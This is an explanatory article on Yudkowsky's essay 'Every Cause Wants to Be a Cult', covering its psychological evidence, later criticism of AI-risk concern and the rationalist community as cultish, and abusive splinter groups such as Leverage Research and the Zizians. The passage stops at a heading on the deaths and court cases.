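# "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" and the charge that concern about AI risk is cultish

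## What does "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" claim, and what is it based on?

*Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* is a short essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, posted on 12 December 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. The essay argues that any group with an unusual goal slides toward cult-like behaviour unless its members keep working to prevent it. Yudkowsky also did much to spread the idea that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Critics have since called the movement that formed around his writing a doomsday cult. In 2025 a splinter group, the Zizians, drew wide attention over suspected links to four killings.

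That movement is the rationalist community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts between 2006 and 2009, which his readers call the Sequences, and in 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong. Many of his readers settled in the San Francisco Bay Area, some in shared houses. Rationalists try to form accurate beliefs and act on them effectively, drawing heavily on probability theory and research on cognitive bias. The community includes two Bay Area organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs courses in reasoning. It has no clear boundary and overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people who fear AI have nothing to do with either movement.

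In everyday speech, a cult is a group, usually centered on a leader or a doctrine, that controls and harms its members. Many scholars of religion write "new religious movement" instead, because calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has described it. Yudkowsky uses the word more loosely, for a cluster of bad habits that a group can have to a greater or lesser degree. *Death Spirals and the Cult Attractor*, an index page for his essays on the subject, lists them as runaway admiration, peer pressure, the expulsion of dissenters and, often, defensiveness about something the group thinks is perfect.

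### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky starts from a news story by Cade Metz, then a reporter at the technology site The Register. Metz alleged that Wikipedia's top administrators kept a secret mailing list, had become obsessed with banning critics, and had banned one productive editor because an administrator took the editor's productivity as proof of spying for Wikipedia Review, a forum critical of the encyclopedia. Yudkowsky had not checked the allegations, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

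Yudkowsky focuses on how a reader would explain the story about Wikipedia. A reader might suppose that only people with a totalitarian streak would try to become the world's authority on everything. Psychologists call this kind of inference correspondence bias, which means attributing behaviour to a person's character when the situation explains it well enough. For example, we see a stranger kick a vending machine and conclude that he is an angry person, but when we kick it ourselves, we blame the late bus and the machine that took our money. Yudkowsky writes that if the story about Wikipedia is true, ordinary human nature accounts for it.

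He then compares a group to a house in summer, which stays cooler than the street only while the air conditioner runs. In his comparison, a group drifts toward cultishness without continued effort, just as the house warms up when the air conditioner is off. He also calls cultishness an "attractor", a mathematical term for a state that a changing system tends to move into from many different starting points.

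Yudkowsky says that a good cause doesn't make its followers less prone to status games and leader worship, because believing one true thing leaves the rest of human psychology unchanged. He applies this to his own cause as well, saying that calling a group's great idea "rationality" doesn't protect the group from these tendencies.

Finally, he argues that cultishness comes in degrees, and he uses science, which he considers the noblest cause of all, as his example. People can measure whether journals accept papers more readily from famous authors than from unknown ones at unknown institutions, which journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and how well the hiding works. They can then reduce the bias a little. A member who thinks the only question is whether the group is a cult feels bound by loyalty to answer no, and then has no reason to look for such biases.

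### Admiration and hostility

The essay barely explains why groups would drift toward cultishness. The reasons are in its companion pieces, most of them from the same few weeks.

*Affective Death Spirals* begins with the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality of a person or idea raise one's opinion of all the others. A handsome man seems more honest, and seeming honest may make him seem a little more handsome. This feedback usually dies out, but it may not when it involves a great leader or a world-saving theory, because the believer keeps looking for new things to explain with it and takes each success as confirmation. Yudkowsky's example is a Communist who sees the wisdom of Marx in every hamburger and every missed promotion. He calls the process an affective death spiral, or happy death spiral.

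Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each admiring belief prompts k further ones on average. A single belief then leads to 1 + k + k² + … beliefs in total, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. The total is 2 for k = 0.5 and 10 for k = 0.9, and it grows without limit at k = 1. A modest increase in how suggestible people are can therefore turn mild enthusiasm into runaway admiration. Nobody has measured k, however. The halo effect is an old and well-documented finding in psychology, but the runaway growth is Yudkowsky's extrapolation from it, and he says he is speaking metaphorically.

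Yudkowsky bases his claim about hostility to outsiders on a summer camp experiment. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 well-adjusted boys from Oklahoma City to a camp in two groups of 11, each at first unaware of the other. The groups became the Rattlers and the Eagles, and within days they were burning flags and raiding cabins. In *The Robbers Cave Experiment* Yudkowsky writes that dividing the boys was "quite sufficient" to create hostility, without the contests the researchers had planned.

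The researchers' own account only partly supports Yudkowsky. Division did produce rivalry, but it took prizes and manipulation by the staff to turn the rivalry into a feud. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that each group wanted to challenge the other as soon as it learned the other existed, and that the Rattlers resented the strangers on "their" ball field before meeting them. The insults came later than Yudkowsky says. By the time the boys first met face to face, the staff had announced a tournament with a trophy, medals and a knife for every boy on the winning side. The staff also adjusted the points for cabin inspections and skits to keep the scores close. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag without prompting, but the staff then arranged breakfast so that the Rattlers would find the remains first. A similar attempt in 1953 had ended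 early because the boys blamed the camp's management for the friction.

The feud was also reversible. Shared meals and fireworks didn't ease it, but having to deal with a blocked water supply and a stalled truck together did. On the way home, the Rattlers spent the $5 they had won in a bean-toss contest on malted milks for both groups.

### Evaporative cooling and the flying saucers

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, a companion essay from 7 December 2007, tries to explain why a cult might become more fervent after a failed prophecy or a scandal. Yudkowsky argues that the doubters leave, which raises the average fervour of the group even if none of the remaining members change. He compares this to the way physicists cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape from a trap, which lowers the average energy of those left behind. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort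 of holding a belief that clashes with the evidence or with one's own actions. On that account, the members themselves become more fervent, because people who have given away their property for a belief can't bear to have been wrong.

If a group has ten members whose commitment runs from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. Suppose the four least committed leave after a scandal. The remaining six average 7.5, though none of them has changed their mind. The group is more fervent on average but weaker overall, because its total commitment has fallen from 55 to 45. Those who stay may then become more committed, because they now hear arguments from only one side. The member at 5, who used to be near the middle, is now the most sceptical. If the group drives out the members at 5 and 6 as well, the average rises to 8.5.

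Yudkowsky concludes from this that a group should wait to expel someone until well after it seems justified. He makes exceptions for trolls and spam, and for technical mailing lists, which can't get work done if they admit everyone. He adds that his theory of moderation may not have worked well for him in practice.

His main example of the puzzle was *When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956), one of the best-known books in social psychology. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences and were watching when the date passed without a flood. They reported that the group then received a new message, which said that its light had persuaded God to call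 off the flood. They also reported that the believers, who had previously shunned publicity, eagerly began to spread this message. According to the book, the faith of Martin and her chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, remained "firm, unshaken and lasting".

Much of this appears to be wrong. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines from the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Martin believed extraterrestrials had told her in the spring to spread the news. Charles Laughead had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. He also found that the authors classified similar conversations inconsistently. In early December, Martin spent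 over an hour explaining her doctrine to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the authors counted this as minimal recruiting. On 18 December, after a first missed pickup, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they treated this as evidence of a surge in recruiting.

The observers had also interfered with the group. Its members revered Henry Riecken, one of the three authors, as "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him. When Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead gave the speech in which he said he could not let himself doubt. The researchers took that speech as confirmation of their theory. Riecken then went back in and announced that his faith was restored. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked psychic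 writing.

The group fell apart afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a physical pickup, and she never defended the prophecy in the two dozen volumes of her later teachings.

Other researchers looked for the same effect and mostly did not find it. According to Kelly's survey, Hardyck and Braden (1962) found no surge in recruiting by a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse did not happen, and Balch and colleagues (1983) watched a Baha'i group lose members, conviction and enthusiasm. Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989) found that failed dates hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. This last result is a problem for Yudkowsky, whose essay opens with the Witnesses' prediction of Armageddon in 1975, the date Singelenberg studied. However, Singelenberg's title quotes the saying "It separated the wheat from the chaff", which is roughly how a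 believer would describe evaporative cooling.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas calls Kelly's focus on recruiting "a bit narrow" and notes that Martin and the Laugheads went deeper into UFO belief after the prophecy failed. Kelly grants that they kept believing in alien contact, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. But he argues that only belief in the failed prophecy itself counts, since that is the belief the book said had survived. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, a reply defending dissonance theory, argues that the 1956 book set five conditions for belief to intensify, and that the theory doesn't claim belief always intensifies or that the effect lasts. This is a fair defense of the theory, which many other experiments support, but not of the book's account of what happened in Martin's house. Kelly's harshest charge,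 that the authors knew their main claims were false, is harder to prove, though their notes do show that they knew of recruiting and meddling that the book played down or left out.

Kelly's account weakens Yudkowsky's argument on one point, because the hardened group he wanted to explain lasted a few weeks at most. The rest of what he took from the book fits what Kelly reports: one member left at once when no saucer came, and several half-believers did drift away first. Nor did Yudkowsky rely on cognitive dissonance, since he was offering a rival explanation. The arithmetic of the ten members holds whatever happened to this group, and it shows that departures can make a group more extreme on average. How often they do, and whether the group still exists a year later, would have to be established separately.

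### The followers of Ayn Rand

The detailed example is the circle around Ayn Rand, the Russian-American novelist whose philosophy, Objectivism, celebrates reason, individualism and capitalism. Michael Shermer, the editor of Skeptic magazine, told the story in *The Unlikeliest Cult in History* (1993), and Yudkowsky retells it in *Guardians of Ayn Rand*. Admirers found nicer and nicer things to say about Rand, and she enjoyed it too much to stop them. She came to treat differences of taste as moral failings. When a friend said he liked Richard Strauss's music, she remarked after he left that the two of them could never be soulmates. She then fell out with her deputy, Nathaniel Branden, and expelled him, after which many moderates left and the loyalists stayed.

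Shermer blamed the doctrine, in particular Rand's conviction that certainty is possible. Yudkowsky replies that the atomic theory of chemistry is pretty certain too, and chemists haven't formed a cult. The reply is a good one, but it proves less than he wants, because any chemist can test the atomic theory, and it has no bearing on whether someone should like Strauss's music. Rand's certainties covered art and morals, and the Ayn Rand Institute holds that her system closed with her death, so anyone who disagrees with any part of it isn't an Objectivist. A doctrine like that plausibly makes it easier for a group to become cultish, even if groups with humbler doctrines can too.

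Yudkowsky wrote in the cooling essay that the institute was reportedly more fanatical than the original circle had been. The historian Jennifer Burns, who worked in Rand's papers, describes an institute that was opening up in *In the Rand Archive* (2017). After more than twenty years, its leaders seemed to have realised that their "circle-the-wagons mentality" had backfired and made Objectivism look like a bizarre cult. To gain academic respectability, they began mentoring young academics and funding established scholars.

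### Do groups get worse by default?

Yudkowsky makes three claims without separating them, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. He seems right that any group is vulnerable, since the boys at Robbers Cave came from stable families and were doing well at school, and Rand's admirers prized independent thought. He also seems right that no special flaw is needed, as long as this isn't taken to mean that flaws make no difference. He names several things that raise the risk, including socially odd beliefs, lofty goals and telling people how to think.

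"Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" claims that groups get worse unless somebody keeps stopping them. Yudkowsky supports this with a comparison to entropy, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Heat spreads out because there are vastly more ways for energy to be spread out than concentrated, and physicists can count them. Nobody has done a similar count for human groups. Testing the claim would require following a large sample of groups for years, including the ones that quietly became dull, and Yudkowsky cites no evidence of this kind.

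The comparison may even support the opposite conclusion. An uncooled house drifts toward the outdoor temperature. A small, intense group is surrounded by ordinary society, which is much less intense, so a group that drifted toward its surroundings would become milder.

Sociologists of religion have described this. The theologian H. Richard Niebuhr argued in *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929) that a sect, a strict group that sets itself against the world around it, rarely stays one beyond the founding generation, because children are born into it without having chosen it. Hard work and thrift also make the members prosperous, which gives them more to lose by being strange. The Methodists are the standard example. Later church–sect theory qualified this a good deal. Bryan Wilson pointed out in 1959 that some kinds of sect keep their distance from the world for generations, and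 Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge held that a group's tension with its surroundings can rise as well as fall.

Evaporative cooling has also happened in reverse in church history. When a church grows comfortable, its zealots often leave to found something stricter. If members 7 to 10 leave the group of ten, the average of those who stay drops from 5.5 to 3.5. Whether the average rises or falls depends on who leaves, and that depends on what upset them. Many groups dissolve instead, as Martin's did. The historian Greg Eghigian, whom Kelly cites, writes that local saucer clubs came and went quickly, and that some lasted no more than a few months.

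Yudkowsky's claim applies to groups "unless they make a constant effort", so he could say that the Methodists and the Ayn Rand Institute made that effort. But if he assumes this of every group that mellows, no group could be evidence against his claim. A more modest version could be tested: young groups of converts, with a revered founder and little need of outsiders' approval, tend to intensify for some years. That is compatible with Niebuhr's account, in which softening takes a generation. It would also cover the rationalist community, which is about twenty years old and consists mostly of people who chose to join.

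### Harm and reasoning instead of the label

The practical advice doesn't depend on settling any of this. In *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky thinks the nervous newcomer who asks "This isn't a cult, is it?" is asking the wrong question. Checklists of cult traits include items, such as a steep hierarchy or distrust of outside critics, that also fit many companies and political parties. Accusers and defenders can always find an item that supports their side. A group that has an inflated opinion of its favourite idea won't necessarily deprive recruits of sleep as well.

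So he would have people consider separately whether the group reasons soundly, isolates its members, exhausts them, takes their savings or threatens those who disagree. If it beats dissenters, that is reason enough not to join, whatever one calls the group. He suspects that the nervousness is mostly a fear of looking odd to one's friends, and he warns that this fear keeps people out of a strange group while their friends are outside it and holds them in once their friends are inside.

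One half of the advice is easier to follow than the other. Members can recognise sleep deprivation and confiscated savings even from inside a group. It is harder for them to judge whether the group's reasoning is sound, because a member in a happy death spiral would think it excellent. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he writes that a real evil guru would also have an elaborate argument for why this is not a cult, so anything he says in his own defence is weak evidence. He considers both of his favourite causes, AI and rationality, to be at risk. People ask him about cultishness much more often in connection with AI, but he says he doesn't know whether the risk there is any higher, only that AI sounds weirder.

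## Who calls AI-risk concern a cult, and how do its members answer?

People who call concern about AI risk a cult make three different charges, often without separating them. The first is that the beliefs resemble a millenarian religion, which expects an imminent and total transformation of the world. The second is that the rationalist community treats its members the way a cult does. The third is that the community has produced cults, such as the Zizians. The first two charges are independent, because a group can expect the end of the world without controlling its members, or control them without holding that belief.

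People have associated the community with cults for most of its existence. In *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/Singularity Institute*, a thread from when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was still called the Singularity Institute, members discussed why Google's autocomplete linked Less Wrong with cults, and thought two wiki pages might be partly to blame. In July 2012 Nitasha Tiku used the phrase "doomsday cult" in the New York Observer, though her point was that people who brand themselves as rationalists are harder to dismiss as one. Members disagreed about whether she was mocking them. In *Article about LW Faith Hope and Singularity*, one called her piece "very nice", while another comment told of a schoolboy who was slow to notice when his classmates made fun of him. The journalist Tom Chivers wrote a book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), about how seriously to take the community.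 In *Book Review*, Scott Aaronson sums up one of its questions as whether members are "just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult".

### The resemblance to a religion

The philosopher Émile Torres has pressed the religious comparison hardest. Torres spent about a decade promoting longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effects on the far future, before turning against it. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres describes a promised paradise, where enhanced humans colonise space and trillions of happy digital minds live in vast computers, and an apocalypse, where a misaligned AI kills everyone first.

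Torres worries about what such beliefs could justify. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström gives an example in which the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. If the future would otherwise hold a thousand trillion people, that chance amounts to an expected loss of a billion lives, over ten times the population of Germany. A president who took the arithmetic literally might bomb the whole country.

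Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, suggests that this complaint is really about analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. Philosophers also argue about whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire. The point about thought experiments is fair, but philosophers who write about embryos don't usually have a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars acting on their conclusions. Torres was also writing just after Yudkowsky proposed an international treaty that countries would enforce with military strikes, even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky denies ever calling for individual terrorism.

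The comparison reached a much larger audience in August 2025, when The New York Times published Cade Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). Yudkowsky's 2007 essay had started from an earlier Metz story about Wikipedia. Metz called Lighthaven, the community's conference campus in Berkeley, a temple, and likened the Tuesday readings of the Sequences to Bible study. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, told him that with billions at stake and lives changing around the world because of one group's "eccentric vision", it wouldn't take much more to make this a cult.

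Money and influence aren't signs of a cult, however, or every large foundation would be one. Epstein's stronger criticism is that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future". That describes some people in these movements, but Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points out that effective altruists have also paid for bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A. She cites an estimate that this work has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries.

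The best evidence for the resemblance is a holiday, Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, first held it in 2011 for nineteen friends in a New York apartment. In early December 2025, nearly 500 people came to the Berkeley celebration. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a live band, a 28-person choir and chandeliers that dimmed one by one as the songs and speeches moved from the distant past toward the future. At the darkest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, "Guys… I don’t think we’re gonna make it." Arnold thought this might be "the last Solstice", according to Hayden Royster in *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*. Afterwards, people could gather around a firepit to recover.

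Solstice is openly religious in form. Arnold set out to build a ritual and has called himself a "village priest". People took different things from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was there, writes in *Little Echo* that humanity is "not the favorite" but that things could easily go either way, and that people can still do a lot. Another participant, a churchgoing Christian who works at an AI safety office, went to a Berkeley Solstice partly because about five people wanted to hear a Christian's opinion of it. The participant then rejected the evening's overarching narrative in a post titled *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*.

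Metz implied that the beliefs rest on faith, which ritual doesn't show. He had written of "near-religious concerns" about AI, and in an audio commentary he called the prediction that AI will soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith". A week later the rationalist blogger Zack Davis challenged him, and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis asked whether Metz saw any difference between an uncertain argument and a leap of faith, and cited the research group METR, which had found that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that METR had also found AI slowing programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop.

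These are reasonable objections to a forecast, but they treat it as an argument from evidence, which was Davis's point. Davis also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI risk and clearly didn't get his fears from the community's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him. That shows the question is disputed, and a good reporter could have written that. Reporters have used religious language for Hinton too. AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) begins by likening him to "a modern-day prophet".

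### Prophecies and forecasts

A better test of whether a belief about the future is religious is how its holders respond to what happens. Dorothy Martin predicted a flood on a fixed date, whereas the best-known AI forecasts are probabilities that the forecasters revise in public. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", moved its estimates sharply earlier. The forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

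Forecasters who give such numbers can also turn out to be wrong, though less dramatically than Martin. Suppose a reader equally trusts a forecaster who gave 65 percent and a sceptic who gave 5 percent. If the predicted event hasn't happened by the start of 2028, the forecaster had given that outcome a 35 percent chance and the sceptic 95 percent. The reader should then trust the sceptic about 2.7 times as much as the forecaster, who has lost real credibility but hasn't been refuted.

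A critic can reply that failed prophets also move their dates. The reply has some force, since a forecaster who always finds a reason to wait another two years would be hard to tell from a failed prophet. It helps that the AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions; in 2025 it made them later. It also forecasts abilities that people can check, whereas nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction. Some members worry about what happens if the near dates pass. A commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* wished that someone prominent would say that superintelligence would kill everyone but may be a long way off, so that somebody still has credibility when the dates have passed.

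### The same word for the people who build AI

Critics also use the religious comparison against people who want AI as soon as possible. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres sees "doomers" and "accelerationists" as rivals within a single faith, in a "clash of eschatologies". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, told a conservative audience that the tech world had created a "trendy millenarian cult" that expects AI to meet all its material, social and spiritual needs. He listed venture capitalists, AI developers and rationalists among its members. When a fellow LessWrong user asked why he had included rationalists, many of whom agree with him about superintelligence, Miller replied that he considers himself a rationalist in many ways. He said he had meant that the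 groups overlap, and that many rationalists had gone to work for AI companies.

Matthew d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, applies the word "cult" to a single company, the maker of the AI model Claude. He wrote just after Anthropic had sold shares to the public in the largest such offering in history. He accuses its leaders of making pious claims about averting an apocalypse while bringing one closer, and says their "collective presumption" has led them to cult-like places. This is mainly a charge of hypocrisy, and it would be just as serious without the word "cult".

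Torres and Miller have a point about the overlap. According to The New York Times, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. But critics apply the same label to people who want to ban superintelligence and to people who are racing to build it, so we can learn very little from it about what either group does to its members.

### Does the community work like a cult?

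In 2023 Torres also argued that the community operates like a cult. About ten effective altruists had just published a long critique of their own movement anonymously, because they feared for their careers, funding and access to its events. Torres had received anonymous threats, including one that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps". A prominent insider in San Francisco, whom Torres doesn't name, said the scene had become a "full grown apocalypse cult".

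One unnamed witness is weak evidence, and nobody knows who sent the threats. The anonymous critique is better evidence. It appeared on the movement's own forum, which a cult would hardly have allowed, but its writers were still afraid to sign it. In a small field where the same people may be a person's employer, funder, landlord and friends, falling out with them can do that person serious harm even if nobody is giving orders. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, told Metz that a training programme held at Lighthaven is a more important way into AI safety than academia.

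Yudkowsky gave his own answer much earlier, in *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, from March 2009. He says that the accusation used to frighten him, because he couldn't tell whether his readers agreed with him for good reasons. Then he found people on the forum Hacker News making the same accusation against its owner, the investor Paul Graham. Graham had written some popular essays and funded start-ups, but he didn't ask for donations, build AI or try to save the world. His accusers nonetheless compared the founders' long hours to the sleep deprivation that cults use, and said that asking them to move to the Bay Area separated them from friends and family. Yudkowsky concluded that nonconformists are uncomfortable with strong admiration of any kind. He thought the most cultish-looking thing on Hacker News was people showing off how willing they were to disagree with Graham.

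The comparison shows that people will call a group a cult on very little evidence. It doesn't clear Yudkowsky, because his own case had the features he listed as absent from Graham's, such as a mission to save the world. He had also named lofty goals as a risk factor himself. One commenter agreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything, but he knew that most people who say that about a charismatic leader are followers, and that feeling like an exception didn't prove he was one.

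After the Times article, a rationalist tried a more systematic defence on LessWrong. He searched for "warning signs of a cult", took the first list Google returned, and went through all ten signs.

| Warning sign | His answer |
|---|---|
| Absolute authority without accountability | No leadership or central organisation gives members orders |
| No tolerance for criticism or questions | Effective altruists paid prizes for the best criticism of their movement |
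| No meaningful financial disclosure | The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes its records back to 2007 and a list of its mistakes |
| Unreasonable fear of the outside world | Members are only wary of hostile journalists |
| A belief that people who leave are always wrong | "Post-rationalists" who left are mostly on good terms with those who stayed |
| Abuse of members | Harassment has happened, but there is no pattern and no cover-up |
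| Records, books or articles documenting abuses | Members don't dwell on unfair treatment by critics |
| Followers never feel good enough | Conceded |
| A belief that the leader is always right | Every member he has met disagrees with Yudkowsky about something |
| The leader as the only source of truth | Same answer |

He concedes the eighth sign because he knows rationalists who feel guilty for not being rational enough and effective altruists who feel guilty for not being altruistic enough. He sometimes feels this guilt himself.

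Two of his other answers are weak. In March 2023 Bloomberg reported that eight women had alleged misconduct in the community. Eight allegations don't show whether abuse is more common there than elsewhere, the comparison he asks critics to make. But he offers no figures either, and still says he can "confidently" rule out a pattern. He also seems to have misread the seventh sign, which is about documented abuses by the group. He answers as if it were about abuses the group has suffered. Bloomberg's report is the kind of document the list describes.

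A commenter then went through the same list as a Mormon might, to argue that nearly every group passes such a test when its own members judge the answers. Such a Mormon could say that members hold a vote of confidence in their leaders every year, that young people get a guide that encourages questions, and that the church audits its finances internally. Its fear of outsiders has a basis in history, since Missouri's governor once ordered that Mormons be exterminated or expelled. Prophets have made mistakes, and anyone can receive personal revelation.

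This is a strong objection to the method, and Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about checklists in *Cultish Countercultishness*. But some of the ten answers are still useful because an outsider can check them, by reading GiveWell's accounts, finding the winning essays in the criticism contest and asking former members how people treated them after they left. Those answers deserve more weight than a member's assurance that everyone welcomes questions. On the evidence so far, the community looks much less controlling than a typical cult, but it can be hard on people whose work, home and friendships all depend on it. Ozy Brennan, a member who interviewed others for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional" but some groups within it "wildly dysfunctional".

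"Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" is largely missing from this argument. Neither Metz's article nor Torres's 2023 essay mentions it, though both could have quoted it as an admission. Yudkowsky presented his 2009 reply as a follow-up to *Cultish Countercultishness* instead. The ten-sign defence doesn't mention it either, and tries to prove that the group is not a cult, which is what Yudkowsky's essay had warned loyal members would do.

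### The backlash of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had said much the same. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

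Lichtenberg's explanation is partly that the public had already turned against data centres, and partly that a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. He adds that repetition has this effect on true claims as well as false ones, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

Critics quickly turned to the source of such warnings. Duncan argues that the public can't judge the warnings without knowing the subculture behind them, and he tells its history in religious terms, with a prophet, apostles and a feast day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) makes the narrower claim that Coxon's resignation was part of a media strategy by "an organized ideological group", not the act of an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. Coxon had been a fellow at a London "college of political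 technology" that reportedly took money from effective altruist funds, and according to the Capital Research Center he received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation close to the movement.

Goertzel calls the scholarship figure "online gossip" and accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's warning is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because a warning from someone who already feared AI is less surprising than one from someone who had changed his mind. But joining an organisation to change it from within and timing one's exit for effect are ordinary politics, so they aren't signs of a cult.

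In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) looked at who was spreading the criticism. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, so he isn't neutral. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Tweets making each attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the advocacy group Leading the Future. The White House also shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

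This is good evidence that people with a stake in avoiding regulation amplified the charge. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because critics reacting to the same news will also post at the same time. Johnston searched for accounts pushing these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. He also found that people with no known ties posted heavily, including some on the left who think fears about AI are industry hype.

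He also acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the opposite message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some people in AI safety were sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation. In the Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION*, Justin Wang (2026) accuses effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to use political committees, philanthropies and research groups to build support for a government-mandated slowdown.

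Industry money can't explain where the charge came from, since Torres was making it in 2023 and Metz's article appeared a year before Coxon resigned. Not all of its fiercest proponents side with the industry, either. Ten days after the resignation, Torres (2026) again called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, and warned that Anthropic's share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars.

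## Why have abusive groups formed around the rationalist community?

In an August 2025 article in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan counted about six small groups with very odd ideas that had formed among rationalists. Some seem to have harmed nobody. The best-known harmful ones are the research institute Leverage Research, the festival camp Black Lotus, and the Zizians, whom the authorities link to six deaths.

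Leverage Research, a nonprofit founded in 2011, tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was meant to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Staff drew diagrams of people's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Later, many researchers came to think that harmful mental processes, which they called demons, could pass from one mind to another. The term was at first a metaphor. Staff had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even when deciding who should pick up the groceries, and eventually factions fought each other with occult rituals. People who had been there told Brennan that no single person was to blame. For example, a trainer who broke someone down in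 a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of her own panic attacks.

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert, and took some of its ideas from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Its leader was Brent Dill, whom Asterisk describes as an alleged rapist. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. One interviewee thought this cynicism did more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took them so long to trust people again. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job for years until Dill put him in charge of building the camp. The interviewee found that he could run a team of a dozen people, and he still values that.

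The Zizians take their name from Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came to the Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI. Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) reported about ten known members. They are mostly radical vegans and anarchists, and they don't use the name or consider themselves a group. LaSota fell out with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which she and her associates accused of discriminating against trans women and misusing donations. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against a CFAR event.

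### The deaths and the court cases

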